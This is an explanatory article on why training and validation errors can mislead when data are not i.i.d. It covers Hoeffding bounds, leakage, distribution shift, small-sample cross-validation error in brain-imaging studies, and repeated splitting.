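# When the i.i.d. assumption fails and training and validation errors stop being trustworthy estimates of generalisation

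## What training and validation errors estimate, and under what conditions

In supervised machine learning, a computer fits a prediction rule to examples with known answers, and the rule is then applied to new examples whose answers are unknown. Practitioners want to know how well the rule will do on the new examples. They can't measure this in advance, so they estimate it with two averages. The training error is the average loss (a numerical penalty for a wrong prediction) on the examples used for fitting, and the validation error is the average loss on examples kept out of it. Both estimates rely on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all of them, old and new, come from one probability distribution and none influences another. Real data often violate this assumption. Patients differ between hospitals, soil samples taken a metre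 apart are nearly identical, and large image collections contain duplicates. Practitioners can still compute both errors in such cases, and the results look no different from trustworthy ones.

### Data points, loss and risk

*Federated Learning* (Jung, 2026), a textbook, uses weather forecasting as an example. A data point is a day's weather at one station of the Finnish Meteorological Institute. Its features are known quantities, such as latitude, longitude and the time of measurement, that form a vector x. Its label y is the quantity to predict, the maximum daytime temperature in degrees Celsius. A hypothesis is a function h that turns the features into a prediction h(x).

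A loss function then measures the mistake as a number. For temperatures, the usual choice is the squared error, (y − h(x))². For yes-or-no questions, it is mostly the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. These conventions do not suit every purpose. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm. A missed fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000, so using a loss that counts the two mistakes equally would lead to choosing the wrong alarm.

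Most learning methods use empirical risk minimisation, which means they choose the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the training set from a set of candidates. In linear regression, the standard example, the candidates have the form h(x) = wᵀx, a weighted sum of the features, and the chosen weights ŵ minimise the average squared error over the m training points. If there are no features and the hypothesis is a single constant, the constant that minimises this error is the mean of the training labels.

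The quantity of real interest is the risk, the expected loss on a new data point from the distribution p(x, y):

R(h) = 𝔼[L((x, y), h)]

For linear regression one can write the risk out in full, given a model of how the data arise. Suppose that labels follow y = w̄ᵀx + u, where w̄ holds the true weights, the features are independent standard normal variables, and u is noise with mean zero and variance σ², uncorrelated with the features. The prediction error of a hypothesis with weights ŵ is then (w̄ − ŵ)ᵀx + u. Square it and take the expected value. The cross term vanishes because noise and features are uncorrelated, the squared first part gives ‖w̄ − ŵ‖² because the features have unit variance, and the squared noise gives σ²:

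R = ‖w̄ − ŵ‖² + σ²

The first term is the price of having the wrong weights, and better data or a better method can reduce it. The second is a floor. With σ² = 4, no forecaster who uses these features can expect a squared error below 4, however clever the method. (Strictly, as Jung points out, the formula treats ŵ as a constant. For weights that come out of a training set, the expected value is conditional on that training set.)

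In practice, w̄, σ² and p(x, y) are unknown, so the risk of an actual forecasting system cannot be calculated from the formula. It has to be estimated by an average over data points.

### How close an average loss comes to the risk

If we fix a hypothesis before looking at a set of n data points, and the points are i.i.d. draws from p(x, y), then its loss on each point is a random variable whose expected value is the risk R. By the law of large numbers, the average E of these losses approaches R as n grows.

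That guarantee says nothing about any particular n. Hoeffding's inequality does, for losses that lie between 0 and 1:

P(|E − R| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the average differs from the risk by more than a margin ε. Setting the right side to δ = 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin at 95% confidence, ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). This is about 0.136 for 100 points, 0.043 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. An error rate of 20% on 100 points is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 34%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many points.

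*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates how many examples are needed to estimate an error rate to within ±0.01 with 95% confidence. The central limit theorem, which treats the average as normally distributed, gives 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives roughly 15,000 in its one-sided version, which bounds the estimate's deviation in one direction only; the two-sided version above requires about 18,400. Hoeffding's inequality requires more examples because its guarantee holds at every sample size, whereas the normal approximation is exact only in the limit.

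The inequality requires a bounded loss. If losses range from 0 to B, the margin is B times as wide. Squared temperature errors have no natural ceiling, so a forecaster must either cap them or use the normal approximation. The 95% refers to the random draw of data points, since the risk of a fixed hypothesis is a fixed number. One sample in twenty may miss that risk by more than the margin, and the sample cannot be used to tell whether this has happened. Seldin compares this to a fair coin that lands heads a thousand times in a row. Somebody who does not know the coin is fair will draw the wrong conclusion, and the only reassurance is that such runs are rare.

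The proof requires independence. It multiplies the total deviation of the losses from their expected values by a constant λ and takes the exponential. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of a large deviation by the expected value of this exponential. The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor for each data point, and because the points are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. Each of these expected values is at most exp(λ²/8), and choosing the best λ gives the bound.

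Without independence, the result itself can fail, not just its proof. Seldin asks readers to construct identically distributed points whose average never approaches its expected value. One solution is to flip a fair coin once and record the result, as 0 or 1, n times. Every entry has the right distribution, with an expected value of one half, but the average is always exactly 0 or exactly 1, however large n is.

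### Why the training error is different

The above assumes a hypothesis fixed in advance. Empirical risk minimisation instead chooses its hypothesis using the training points, so the training error underestimates the generalisation error on average.

When a method picks the candidate with the lowest training error, the expected value of that error is no higher than the risk of the hypothesis picked. Let h* be the candidate with the lowest risk, and ĥ the one that the method picks. The average loss of ĥ on the training points is no higher than that of h*, because the method picked the candidate with the lowest average loss there. Since h* does not depend on the training points, its average loss on them equals R(h*) in expectation. So the expected training error of ĥ is at most R(h*), which is at most R(ĥ) by the definition of h*.

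In the linear model above, with d features and m training points, the expected training error is σ²(1 − d/m), while the expected risk is σ²(1 + d/(m − d − 1)). For σ² = 4, ten features and 50 training points, these are 3.2 and about 5.0. The training error is below the noise floor of 4, the lowest expected error any hypothesis can achieve on new data. With 500 training points, the two values are about 3.9 and 4.1, and the difference hardly matters.

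Seldin explains the difference between training and validation errors through exchangeability, the property that reordering the data points leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If a new data point replaces one of the points used to test a fixed hypothesis, the hypothesis stays the same, so the new point could just as well have been in the sample. Replacing a training point, however, may change which hypothesis the method returns, so training points and new points are no longer exchangeable given the chosen hypothesis.

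The extreme case is pure memorisation. Seldin imagines a classifier that predicts from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the training set is a random sample of n. The candidate classifiers include every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the numbers, so at least one fits the sample perfectly and has zero training error. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and the classifier can only guess for the rest, so its risk is at least one quarter.

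Selection does less harm when there are few candidates to select from. Suppose there are M hypotheses, all fixed before anyone looks at the n points. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a bad miss for each of them, and the chance that at least one of them misses is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. Allow each candidate a failure probability of δ/M, and with probability at least 1 − δ every one of the M averages lies within

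ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

of its risk. This covers the winner too, whichever it turns out to be. For M = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 100, the margin is 0.23, against 0.136 for a single hypothesis. M enters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand candidates to a million widens the margin only to 0.30.

Choosing the classifier with the lowest error on a small sample can make its error rate look much lower than it is. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all guess at random, independently of one another, so that each has a true error rate of 50%. On 100 data points, the lowest error rate among them will typically be about 34%. That figure is calculated correctly, but it understates the selected classifier's true error rate by about 16 percentage points.

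The formula doesn't help with linear regression, because the weights can take any real values. *Lecture 25 Generalization* (Chan, 2020) notes that this makes M, the number of hypotheses, infinite. Learning theorists instead count the different ways the hypotheses can label a finite sample. For some infinite sets of hypotheses, this count grows slowly enough with the sample size to give a useful bound. For deep neural networks, the resulting guarantees are too pessimistic to use. *Dive into Deep Learning* estimates that they would require perhaps trillions of training examples, while the networks often generalise well from thousands. Practitioners therefore rely on held-out data, because a low training error for the most powerful methods is little evidence of either good or poor generalisation.

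### Training, validation and test sets

Practitioners usually split the available data into three parts. They fit hypotheses on the training set. They use the validation set to compare hypotheses and to choose settings that fitting does not determine, such as the number of features or the maximum depth of a decision tree. They use the test set only after all choices are final, to estimate the risk of the selected hypothesis.

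*Validation and Testing* (2022), a set of Duke University course notes, gives an example of choosing the degree of a polynomial to fit to ten training points. As the degree rises from 1 to 9, the training error keeps falling and reaches zero at degree 9, because a polynomial of degree 9 can pass through any ten points with distinct inputs. The validation error is high for degrees 1 and 2, lowest at degree 3, still rather low up to degree 8, and very large at degree 9. The validation error therefore supports choosing degree 3, which the training error could not do. The difference between degrees 3 and 4 is small, though, and with so few validation points the notes treat the choice between them as uncertain.

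Once the validation set has been used to choose the degree, the winning polynomial's validation error is no longer an estimate for a hypothesis fixed in advance. The course notes describe validation as "tainting" its data, just as training does. The nine fitted polynomials were fixed with respect to the validation points before the choice, so the bound for M candidates applies with M = 9 and the taint is mild. After thousands of comparisons, it may not be. A fresh test set removes the problem, but a team that changes its method after seeing the test result has begun to select on that set as well. In Seldin's account, whether an estimate is unbiased depends only on how the dataset is used, not on what it is called.

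When data are too scarce for separate training, validation and test sets, practitioners often use cross-validation. They divide the data into K parts, fit K times, leaving out a different part each time, and average the K errors on the parts left out. Every point is thus used for both training and validation. Each fit uses only (K − 1)/K of the data, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic for the final hypothesis, which is fitted to all the data. Seldin calls the standard procedure a heuristic that is robust in practice but has no theoretical guarantee, and examples where it fails can be constructed.

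Under the i.i.d. assumption, any division of the data into training and validation sets is as good as any other. In practice the order of a file may carry information (it may be alphabetical, say), so Seldin advises shuffling it first, except where the order itself matters. With product reviews collected over several years, for example, fitting on the earlier ones and validating on the later ones gives some idea of how well the classifier will perform on next year's.

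### Three conditions on the held-out points

The i.i.d. assumption combines several requirements, which can fail separately and with different consequences. The validation error E_v is a good estimate of the risk only if the held-out points come from the distribution of interest, have not influenced the hypothesis, are numerous enough, and are sufficiently independent of one another.

Together, the requirements on origin and influence make E_v unbiased. If each held-out point follows p(x, y) and the hypothesis does not depend on it, the expected loss on each point equals the risk. The expected average loss then also equals the risk, even if the held-out points depend on one another. A validation set full of near-duplicates of one another can therefore still be unbiased, because its overestimates and underestimates would cancel over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

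The distribution of interest is the one on which the hypothesis will be used, which may differ from the one that supplied the data. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. People who read English can read both, but the model's accuracy may change dramatically from one to the other. Using a hypothesis can also change the distribution. A program may forecast congestion on a network link quite accurately from past traffic, until the operator reroutes traffic in response to the forecasts and makes them wrong.

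Only the held-out points need to meet this requirement. If a forecaster trains a hypothesis on stations in southern Finland, validates it on a random sample of days from Lapland and intends to use it in Lapland, E_v is still a good estimate of the risk there. The mismatch probably makes the hypothesis worse, and E_v will reflect that.

Machine-learning researchers use the term leakage when information about held-out points influences which hypothesis is chosen. For example, someone may fit on a held-out point by mistake, or choose among hypotheses by their held-out errors. Less obviously, a training point may nearly duplicate a held-out point, so that fitting the first in effect fits the second. Leakage usually lowers E_v, bringing it closer to the training error and below the risk.

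The remaining requirement, on number and independence, makes E_v precise. If the losses on n independent held-out points each have variance s², their average has variance s²/n. If instead every pair of losses has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(s²/n)·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is what n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent points would give. That number is the effective sample size. For 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.1 it is just under 10. For a million points with the same correlation it is still just under 10, because as n grows the expression approaches 1/ρ and stays there. A margin computed from Hoeffding's inequality with n = 1,000 would be far too narrow for such data.

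Adding independent held-out points makes an imprecise estimate of generalisation error more precise, but it does not remove bias. If the estimate is biased, the extra points only narrow the apparent margin of error around a wrong number, which arguably leaves the analyst worse off. Dependence in the data can cause imprecision, bias or both. Dependence among the held-out points reduces precision, while dependence between held-out and training points produces leakage, which biases the estimate.

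### Reading the two errors against a baseline

Practitioners usually compare E_v with the training error E_t and with a baseline, which is an estimate of how low the error could reasonably go. Jung lists three sources for a baseline: a probabilistic model, from which one can compute the lowest achievable risk; an existing method that is unsuitable for use, perhaps because it takes too much computation; and human experts, such as experienced dermatologists for a program that detects skin cancer in images. Jung gives a diagnosis for each of four patterns in how the three numbers compare. Suppose the baseline for the temperature forecast is 4.

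If E_t is 3.9 and E_v is 4.1, all three figures agree. Under i.i.d. sampling, there is then no sign of overfitting, in which a hypothesis fits chance features of its training points, and little point in trying to improve the method. Without i.i.d. data, this reassuring pattern is the most misleading one, because randomly splitting a dataset produces two similar parts even if the dataset doesn't represent the cases to be predicted. If all the data come from the coast and the forecasts are for inland towns, E_t and E_v will still agree, but neither will measure the error for the towns. Leakage can produce the same pattern, since a hypothesis that has memorised its training points will also have a low E_v if many of the validation points are copies of them.

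If E_t is 3 and E_v is 9, the validation error is far above the training error, and the usual diagnosis is overfitting. Jung's remedies are more training data or a smaller set of candidate models, obtained by using fewer features, shallower trees, fewer network layers, or a penalty on large weights. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, however, the best deep-learning models often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and the gap matters only where it prevents a lower risk. The overfitting diagnosis also relies on the assumption that both sets come from the same distribution. If the training data come from summer days and the validation data from winter days, the gap may have nothing to do with the number of features, and adding more summer days will not close it.

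When both errors are high and close together, say 12 and 12.5, the hypothesis underfits its training data. Either the set of candidates contains nothing good enough, in which case a larger set should help, or the optimisation procedure failed to find a good candidate that was there. This diagnosis depends on the baseline against which the errors are judged high. The baseline is also an error on some distribution, and the comparison makes sense only if that distribution is the same. For example, dermatologists' accuracy on sharp clinical photographs is an unfair standard for a program that works on blurred phone snapshots. A developer who took the shortfall for a defect of the model might enlarge the model to no purpose.

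A training error far above the validation error, such as 9 against 3, is unusual. By the argument about h* and ĥ, the expected training error cannot exceed the expected validation error under i.i.d. sampling, at least when the method finds the minimum. A modest reversal can occur by chance. Jung gives two possible explanations for a large one, each a failure of a condition for the law of large numbers. There may be too few points, so that an unlucky split has put the easy ones into the validation set, or the points may not behave like i.i.d. draws. Jung suggests enlarging the validation set first, and testing the data for violations of the i.i.d. assumption if the reversal persists when both sets are large.

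Jung suggests enlarging the validation set by collecting and labelling new points or by data augmentation, which adds altered or synthetic copies of existing points. Augmentation deserves some doubt, because each copy depends on its original and so adds far less information than a new point. If slight alterations expand a validation set from 20 easy days to 2,000, for example, it still covers only the original 20.

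Of the four patterns, only the reversal by itself suggests that the i.i.d. assumption has failed. Each of the others can occur when the assumption holds, but a violation can produce the same pattern, and the two errors alone are not enough to distinguish the cases. Distinguishing them also requires knowing where the points came from, which of them belong together, and who has already used them for what.

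### Ways in which a distribution can change

When the held-out points come from one distribution and the points of interest from another, it helps to know what differs. The joint distribution of features and labels factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y|x) = p(y)·p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of features, p(y|x) is the distribution of labels given the features, p(y) is the distribution of labels, and p(x|y) is the distribution of features given the label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift by which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

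Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, suppose a linear regression predicts temperature from a single feature, with a noise variance of 4 and a weight that is off by 0.5. When the feature has unit variance, the risk is 0.5² + 4 = 4.25. If the same hypothesis is applied in a region where the feature's standard deviation is four times as large, the risk rises to 0.25 × 16 + 4 = 8, because the error in the weight is multiplied by larger feature values. That error, which was too small to notice on the original data, now accounts for half of the risk.

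Under label shift, also known as prior probability shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends this assumption for medical diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, so a disease may become rarer while its symptoms stay the same in those who have it. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of the sick and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy. In a study where half of the people are sick, its error rate is 17.5%, and 93% of its positive results are correct. If the classifier and the disease stay the same but only 1% of the population is sick, the error rate drops to about 5%, but only 12% of the positive results are correct. A rule that declares everybody healthy would have an error rate of 1% in that population.

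Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, if someone moves a station's thermometer from the shade to a sunny wall, it might then record temperatures two degrees higher for the same features. In the example with a risk of 4.25, this constant offset adds its square, 4, and raises the risk to 8.25. The definition of a label can also change, as when physicians revise the criteria for a diagnosis. Detecting a pure concept shift requires new labels because the distribution of the features is unchanged, whereas covariate shift can be detected from the features alone.

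These types are idealised, and field data may fit none of them. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow an assumption for common tasks, and studies a type that combines the two. Researchers keep proposing such types because, as the paper notes, meaningful prediction of the new labels is not feasible without some assumption about the nature of the shift.

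The error on new data can be bounded without assuming that the shift is strictly of one type. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, bound it by the error on the old data plus a term for the change in features and a term for the change in labels given features. They also found a problem with the usual definition of concept shift, which compares p(y|x) at the same x in both datasets and so needs a value from each. If the old data contain no day below −10 °C, they define no relation between features and label for a day at −25 °C, so whether that relation has changed has no definite answer. Chen and Xia instead use optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total distance, to pair each region of the old data with nearby regions of the new, and then compare the labels within the pairs. The result is well defined even where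 the two datasets do not overlap, but it requires assuming that neither the hypothesis nor the loss changes too steeply from one point to the next.

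## Brain scans: how far a small validation set can miss

Neuroscientists train classifiers to tell from a brain scan what a person is looking at, or whether the person has a disorder such as schizophrenia. Scanner time is expensive and volunteers tire, so the datasets are small. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, gathered the sample sizes of 642 such studies from four reviews and a literature search, and found a median of 89. Depending on the study, a sample is a person or a single trial, such as one picture shown to one person. Even when a study's held-out points are i.i.d. draws that had no part in the fitting, there are too few of them for E_v to be precise.

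### An unlucky split, worked by hand

Suppose a laboratory has scanned 100 people. It fits a classifier to 80 of them and validates it on the other 20. The classifier's true error rate is 25%, which the laboratory does not know. If the 20 people are independent draws, the number of mistakes k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin:

P(k) = C(20, k) · 0.25^k · 0.75^(20−k)

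Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people the classifier gets wrong. The formula gives 0.3% for no mistakes, 2.1% for one and 6.7% for two. These add up to about 9%, so roughly one laboratory in eleven will see an error of 10% or less from a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time. The chance of eight or more mistakes, an apparent error of at least 40%, is similar, at 10%. With 100 validation points instead of 20, an apparent error of 10% or less would occur only about once in 7,000 attempts.

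If ten laboratories each run this study on their own participants, the chance that at least one can report an accuracy of 90% or better is about 62%.

When one class is rare, a validation set provides less evidence than its size suggests. *Validating the Validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2019) gives an example from drug discovery. The same method had AUCs of 0.38, 0.97 and 0.68 on three test sets of 30 to 35 chemical compounds. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The test set behind the 0.97 contained 29 active compounds and one inactive compound. With only one negative case, the AUC is the share of active compounds that outrank it, and 28 out of 29 is 0.97. A slightly different score for the inactive compound could have changed the AUC substantially.

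### How large the errors are in practice

Varoquaux compared cross-validation results with better estimates of the true accuracy in several ways, always with two balanced classes, so chance is 50%. In an earlier experiment on real brain-imaging data, Varoquaux and colleagues had split each dataset into two equal halves, run cross-validation on one half and measured accuracy on the other. The two accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points in about 90% of cases. Cross-validation was too high by at least 10 points in 5% of cases and too low by at least 10 points in another 5%. The comparison is imperfect because the accuracy measured on the second half also has sampling error.

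A public contest offered a check on data that Varoquaux had not prepared. Participants predicted schizophrenia from brain scans of 144 people, with 86 used for training, 30 for a public test set and 28 for a private one. Each entry received two scores, and the differences between them ran to about ±15 points. Both scores contain error, so Varoquaux halves this figure to get the margin of a single score. This arguably makes the margin too small. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the right divisor is √2, which gives about ±11 points. All the entries were also scored on the same 58 people, so the contest covers many classifiers but only one pair of small test sets.

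In a simulation, the true accuracy is known. Varoquaux drew i.i.d. points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, spaced so that a linear classifier would reach 75% accuracy. Each of 1,000 runs applied leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one point at a time, to a small sample, then tested the classifier on 10,000 new points from the same distribution. Cross-validation's margin of error was ±18.9 percentage points for samples of 30, ±10.3 for 100 and ±2.9 for 1,000. Although the i.i.d. assumption held exactly, the errors for samples of 100 were about as large as those on real scans.

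Part of this error is unavoidable at that size. If a classifier with a fixed accuracy of 75% is tested on 100 independent people, the binomial distribution gives a margin of ±7 points for 90% of samples. (The ±13.6 from Hoeffding's bound is wider because it holds for any error rate and covers 95% of samples.) Varoquaux also repeated the simulation with the best possible classifier, constructed from the known distribution without any training. The errors were very similar, so most of the error comes from which people happen to be in the sample, and a better learning method would not remove it. With real scans, the error can exceed the binomial margin because repeated trials from one person are correlated.

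### Choosing among pipelines

A margin of ±10 points is more harmful when researchers can choose between analyses. Brain scans need a lot of processing before they can be classified, and there are many defensible ways to do it. Varoquaux took scans of one person viewing faces and places over 12 sessions and swapped the two labels in every other session, so the scans should not predict the label and the expected accuracy is 50%. He then ran almost 50 ordinary pipelines, which differed in the type of linear classifier, the number of brain locations kept, and how strongly the images were smoothed.

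With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best score was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A researcher who tried the pipelines on four sessions and published the best one would report 71% accuracy for a signal that does not exist. The same selection effect occurred with the 1,000 guessing classifiers, but here there were far fewer candidates and the validation error was noisier. The average score over all pipelines also varied between groups of sessions, so part of the excess over chance came from the sessions themselves.

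A permutation test gives some protection. The analyst repeats the entire analysis many times with randomly shuffled labels and checks how often it scores as well as it did with the real ones. If the analysis includes choosing a pipeline, each shuffled run has to include that choice too. Varoquaux estimated from a rough Google Scholar count that only 15% of studies that decode brain activity from scans used permutations.

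Published accuracies are roughly what one would expect if small studies' estimates have large errors and journals prefer high accuracies. In the reviews that Varoquaux combined, reported accuracy mostly falls as the sample grows, except for depression, where no study had a large sample. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a systematic review, describes the same pattern in psychiatric imaging, with accuracies as high as 95% in small studies but closer to 60–65% in large studies of the same diagnostic question.

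Another possible explanation is that large studies usually combine several hospitals and scanners and a more varied group of patients, which may make the task harder. Varoquaux concedes this, and notes that very few studies have run the same pipeline on both a large mixed group and a small uniform one. One study that did so found that pooling sites improved the prediction of autism, even though autism varies a great deal from person to person. This is evidence against variety being the whole explanation, but it covers only one disorder.

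The obvious way to check whether a model's accuracy was luck is to test it on new people, but most researchers in the field have not done so. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry*, examined 476 studies with 118,137 participants. About 84% of the models had no independent test, and about 52% relied on improper cross-validation. Performance was lower in the studies that validated their models on samples from another country. That drop may reflect a change of population as well as earlier scores that were high by chance. Independent tests are also rare in work on predicting which people at high risk will develop psychosis. The studies covered by the review *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* had between 19 and 274 participants and reported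 accuracies of 80–91%, but only one of them tested its model on an independent group.

### When the training error is the higher one

An unlucky split can also put E_t well above E_v. Jung illustrates this with a model with only three hypotheses, all of which fit the validation points well. Suppose three temperature forecasts have average squared errors of 9, 11 and 14 on the training days. The validation set consists of three mild, settled days when all three forecasts are within about a degree of the actual temperature. Empirical risk minimisation picks the first forecast, which has E_t = 9 but E_v of about 1.

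The validation days are easy for any hypothesis in the model, so E_v mostly reflects the days rather than the choice of forecast. It doesn't show that the forecast does better on new days than on old ones, and it is also useless for comparing the three forecasts. If the second forecast happened to be off by 0.8 degrees where the first was off by 1.0, E_v would rank the second higher, against all the evidence from the training days.

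Before blaming the split, however, one should check that the two numbers measure the same thing, because in neural-network training they often don't. The help page for Keras, a widely used neural-network library, gives reasons why training loss can be much higher than testing loss, and none of them has to do with the data.

One is dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend on any one of them. The software turns dropout off for testing, so the training loss is measured with some units off and the validation loss with all of them on. Penalties on large weights have a similar effect, because the software adds them to the training loss and leaves them out of the test loss.

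Data augmentation, if applied only in training, also makes the training points harder than the validation points. For a linear hypothesis with squared error, one can work out by how much. Replace the features x of a training point by x + n, where n is random noise with mean zero and variance α in each feature. The expected loss on the altered point is

𝔼[(y − wᵀ(x + n))²] = (y − wᵀx)² + α‖w‖²

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The term α‖w‖² is the penalty of ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, and Jung uses this equality to show that augmentation and penalties are two forms of one technique. With α = 0.3 and ‖w‖² = 10, a hypothesis whose error on the original training points is 4 has a training loss of 7. If its validation error is 4.5, that is lower than the training loss, which reverses the usual order even though nothing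 is wrong.

Training and validation losses are also measured at different times. Keras displays the training loss as an average over an epoch, one full pass through the training data, during which the network keeps changing. It computes the validation loss at the end of the epoch. If the loss falls steadily from 10 to 4 during the first epoch, the displayed training loss is about 7, while the validation loss may be 4.5.

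All of these causes disappear if one computes the final hypothesis's average loss on the original training points, with dropout and augmentation switched off and the penalty left out. Only this figure corresponds to E_t. If it is still far above E_v, the next thing to check is how the software split the data. The validation_split option in Keras uses the last rows for validation without shuffling first, which matters if the file is ordered. If the split was random and the sets are small, the simplest check is to split again.

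### What repeated splitting repairs

A lone split wastes information. In the laboratory with 100 people, only 20 contribute to the validation error, and another random split would have chosen a different 20. Suppose the laboratory makes K random splits, refits the classifier each time and averages the K validation errors. Write σ² for the variance of the error from a single split, and τ for the covariance between the errors from two different splits, which is positive because the splits reuse the same people. The variance of the average is then

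Var = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·τ

As with correlated data points, the variance has a floor: however large K is, it cannot fall below τ.

The terms are easy to compute if the classifier is not refitted for each split. With a true error rate of 25% and validation sets of 20, σ² is 0.25 × 0.75/20, or 0.0094. The average error over every possible split equals the classifier's error rate on all 100 people, which has variance 0.25 × 0.75/100, or 0.0019. This variance is τ. The margins that cover 90% of cases are about ±16 points for one split, ±10 for five, ±8 for twenty and ±7 for infinitely many. The last figure is the binomial margin for 100 people. Repeated splitting makes full use of those 100 people but cannot narrow the margin further.

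Suppose the classifier is wrong on only 18 of these 100 people. A single split might show an error of 10% or 30%. The average over many splits will settle at 18%, but the true error rate is still 25%.

Many researchers judge the precision of cross-validation by the spread of the results across folds or splits. They take the sample variance of the K errors and divide it by K, as one would for K independent measurements. The formula shows what goes wrong, because it can also be written as

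Var = (σ² − τ)/K + τ

Whatever all the splits have in common raises or lowers their results together and causes no differences between them. The sample variance of the results therefore estimates σ² − τ, and dividing it by K gives only the first term. The standard error omits τ, the part that further splitting cannot reduce. Worse, it approaches zero as K grows, so an analyst can make it as small as desired by running more splits on the same people. Varoquaux's simulation shows the size of the mistake:

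| Sample size | Leave-one-out: margin from the spread | Leave-one-out: actual margin | 50 random splits: margin from the spread | 50 random splits: actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

For 100 people and 50 splits that each hold out 20, the hand calculation with a fixed classifier gives a margin of ±2.0 based on the spread across splits, but an actual margin of ±7.4. The simulation gives similar values of ±2.0 and ±8.1. Repeated splitting is slightly more accurate than leave-one-out here, but its usual error bar is about four times too narrow.

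In 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a simple correction, which multiplies the sample variance by 1/K plus the ratio of test to training points, instead of by 1/K alone. For 50 splits into 80 training and 20 test people, the multiplier is 0.02 + 0.25, which recovers the ±7.4. The correction is approximate in general because it assumes that the results of two splits have a correlation equal to the share of the data held out. If the correlation is different, the corrected margin can be too wide or too narrow.

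### A test set eleven times as large

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) found that repeated splitting often keeps helping long after the first few splits. One might expect the benefit to end sooner, because repeated splitting can reduce the variance only to a certain limit. By the Nadeau–Bengio approximation, with a fifth of the data held out, five splits already bring the variance to within a factor of two of that limit.

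They measured it as a "sample gain", which is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to match the precision of K splits. Measuring this requires something close to the true risk, so they used large public datasets. They drew small study sets from about 295,000 images of lymph-node tissue and 650,000 restaurant and business reviews, ran cross-validation on each set, and compared the results with the same models' performance on a very large held-out set. After 20 splits, the gain on these real datasets reached about 11.

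The gain depends on the learning method. In simulations with a fifth of each study set held out, ridge regression reached a gain of 4.1 after 20 splits and 4.8 after 200, close to the 4.2 and 4.9 predicted by the variance formula with τ = σ²/5. The gain approaches five because each split tests a fifth of the data, so testing everybody multiplies the test set by five. After 200 splits, a small neural network reached a gain of 10 and a regression on randomly generated features reached 15.

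A gain above five looks impossible at first, because the study set contains only five times as many points as the test set. The additional precision comes from refitting. Two networks trained on different splits often make their mistakes on different images. When 20 of them share the testing, the loss on each image is an average over several networks instead of one network's 0 or 1, and such averages vary less from image to image. Eve and colleagues capture this in a quantity they call redundancy, written ω: the share of the data held out, multiplied by the correlation between the losses of two fits on the points that both tested. The gain is then roughly the effective sample size of K results with correlation ω:

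G ≈ K/(1 + (K − 1)·ω)

If two fits always err on the same points, the correlation is 1, ω is 0.2, and 20 splits give a gain of 4.2. A gain of 11 corresponds to an ω of about 0.04 and a correlation of about 0.2. An analyst can estimate ω from the first three splits, without extra fits, and stop there if it is high. Across 36 combinations of network, sample size and metric on the tissue images, the rank correlation between this early estimate and the eventual gain was −0.90.

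To save computation, many deep-learning researchers keep one split and retrain the network several times from different random starting weights. This averages out the errors specific to each fit, but every run uses the same test points, so the error from that particular sample remains. If the training method has no randomness, retraining produces the same model each time.

Repeated splitting can also uncover training failures that a single split usually misses. With 3,000 training reviews, the language model XLM-RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on most individual splits, but its average was slightly lower because it occasionally failed to learn and scored very badly. A single split ranked BERT higher, matching their average scores, in only 24% of runs. Using 20 splits raised this to 56%, barely better than chance. More splits did not help a significance test within a single run detect such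 differences.

The gain of 11 applies only to the noise from testing, because Eve and colleagues subtract each fitted model's actual risk before computing the variance. It leaves out how much the models differ in quality from one training set to another. The average also describes a learning method over many fits, while a hospital will use only one fitted model. The real-data experiments cover just two domains, since few datasets are large enough to give a close estimate of the true risk.

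### Luck of the split and luck of the sample

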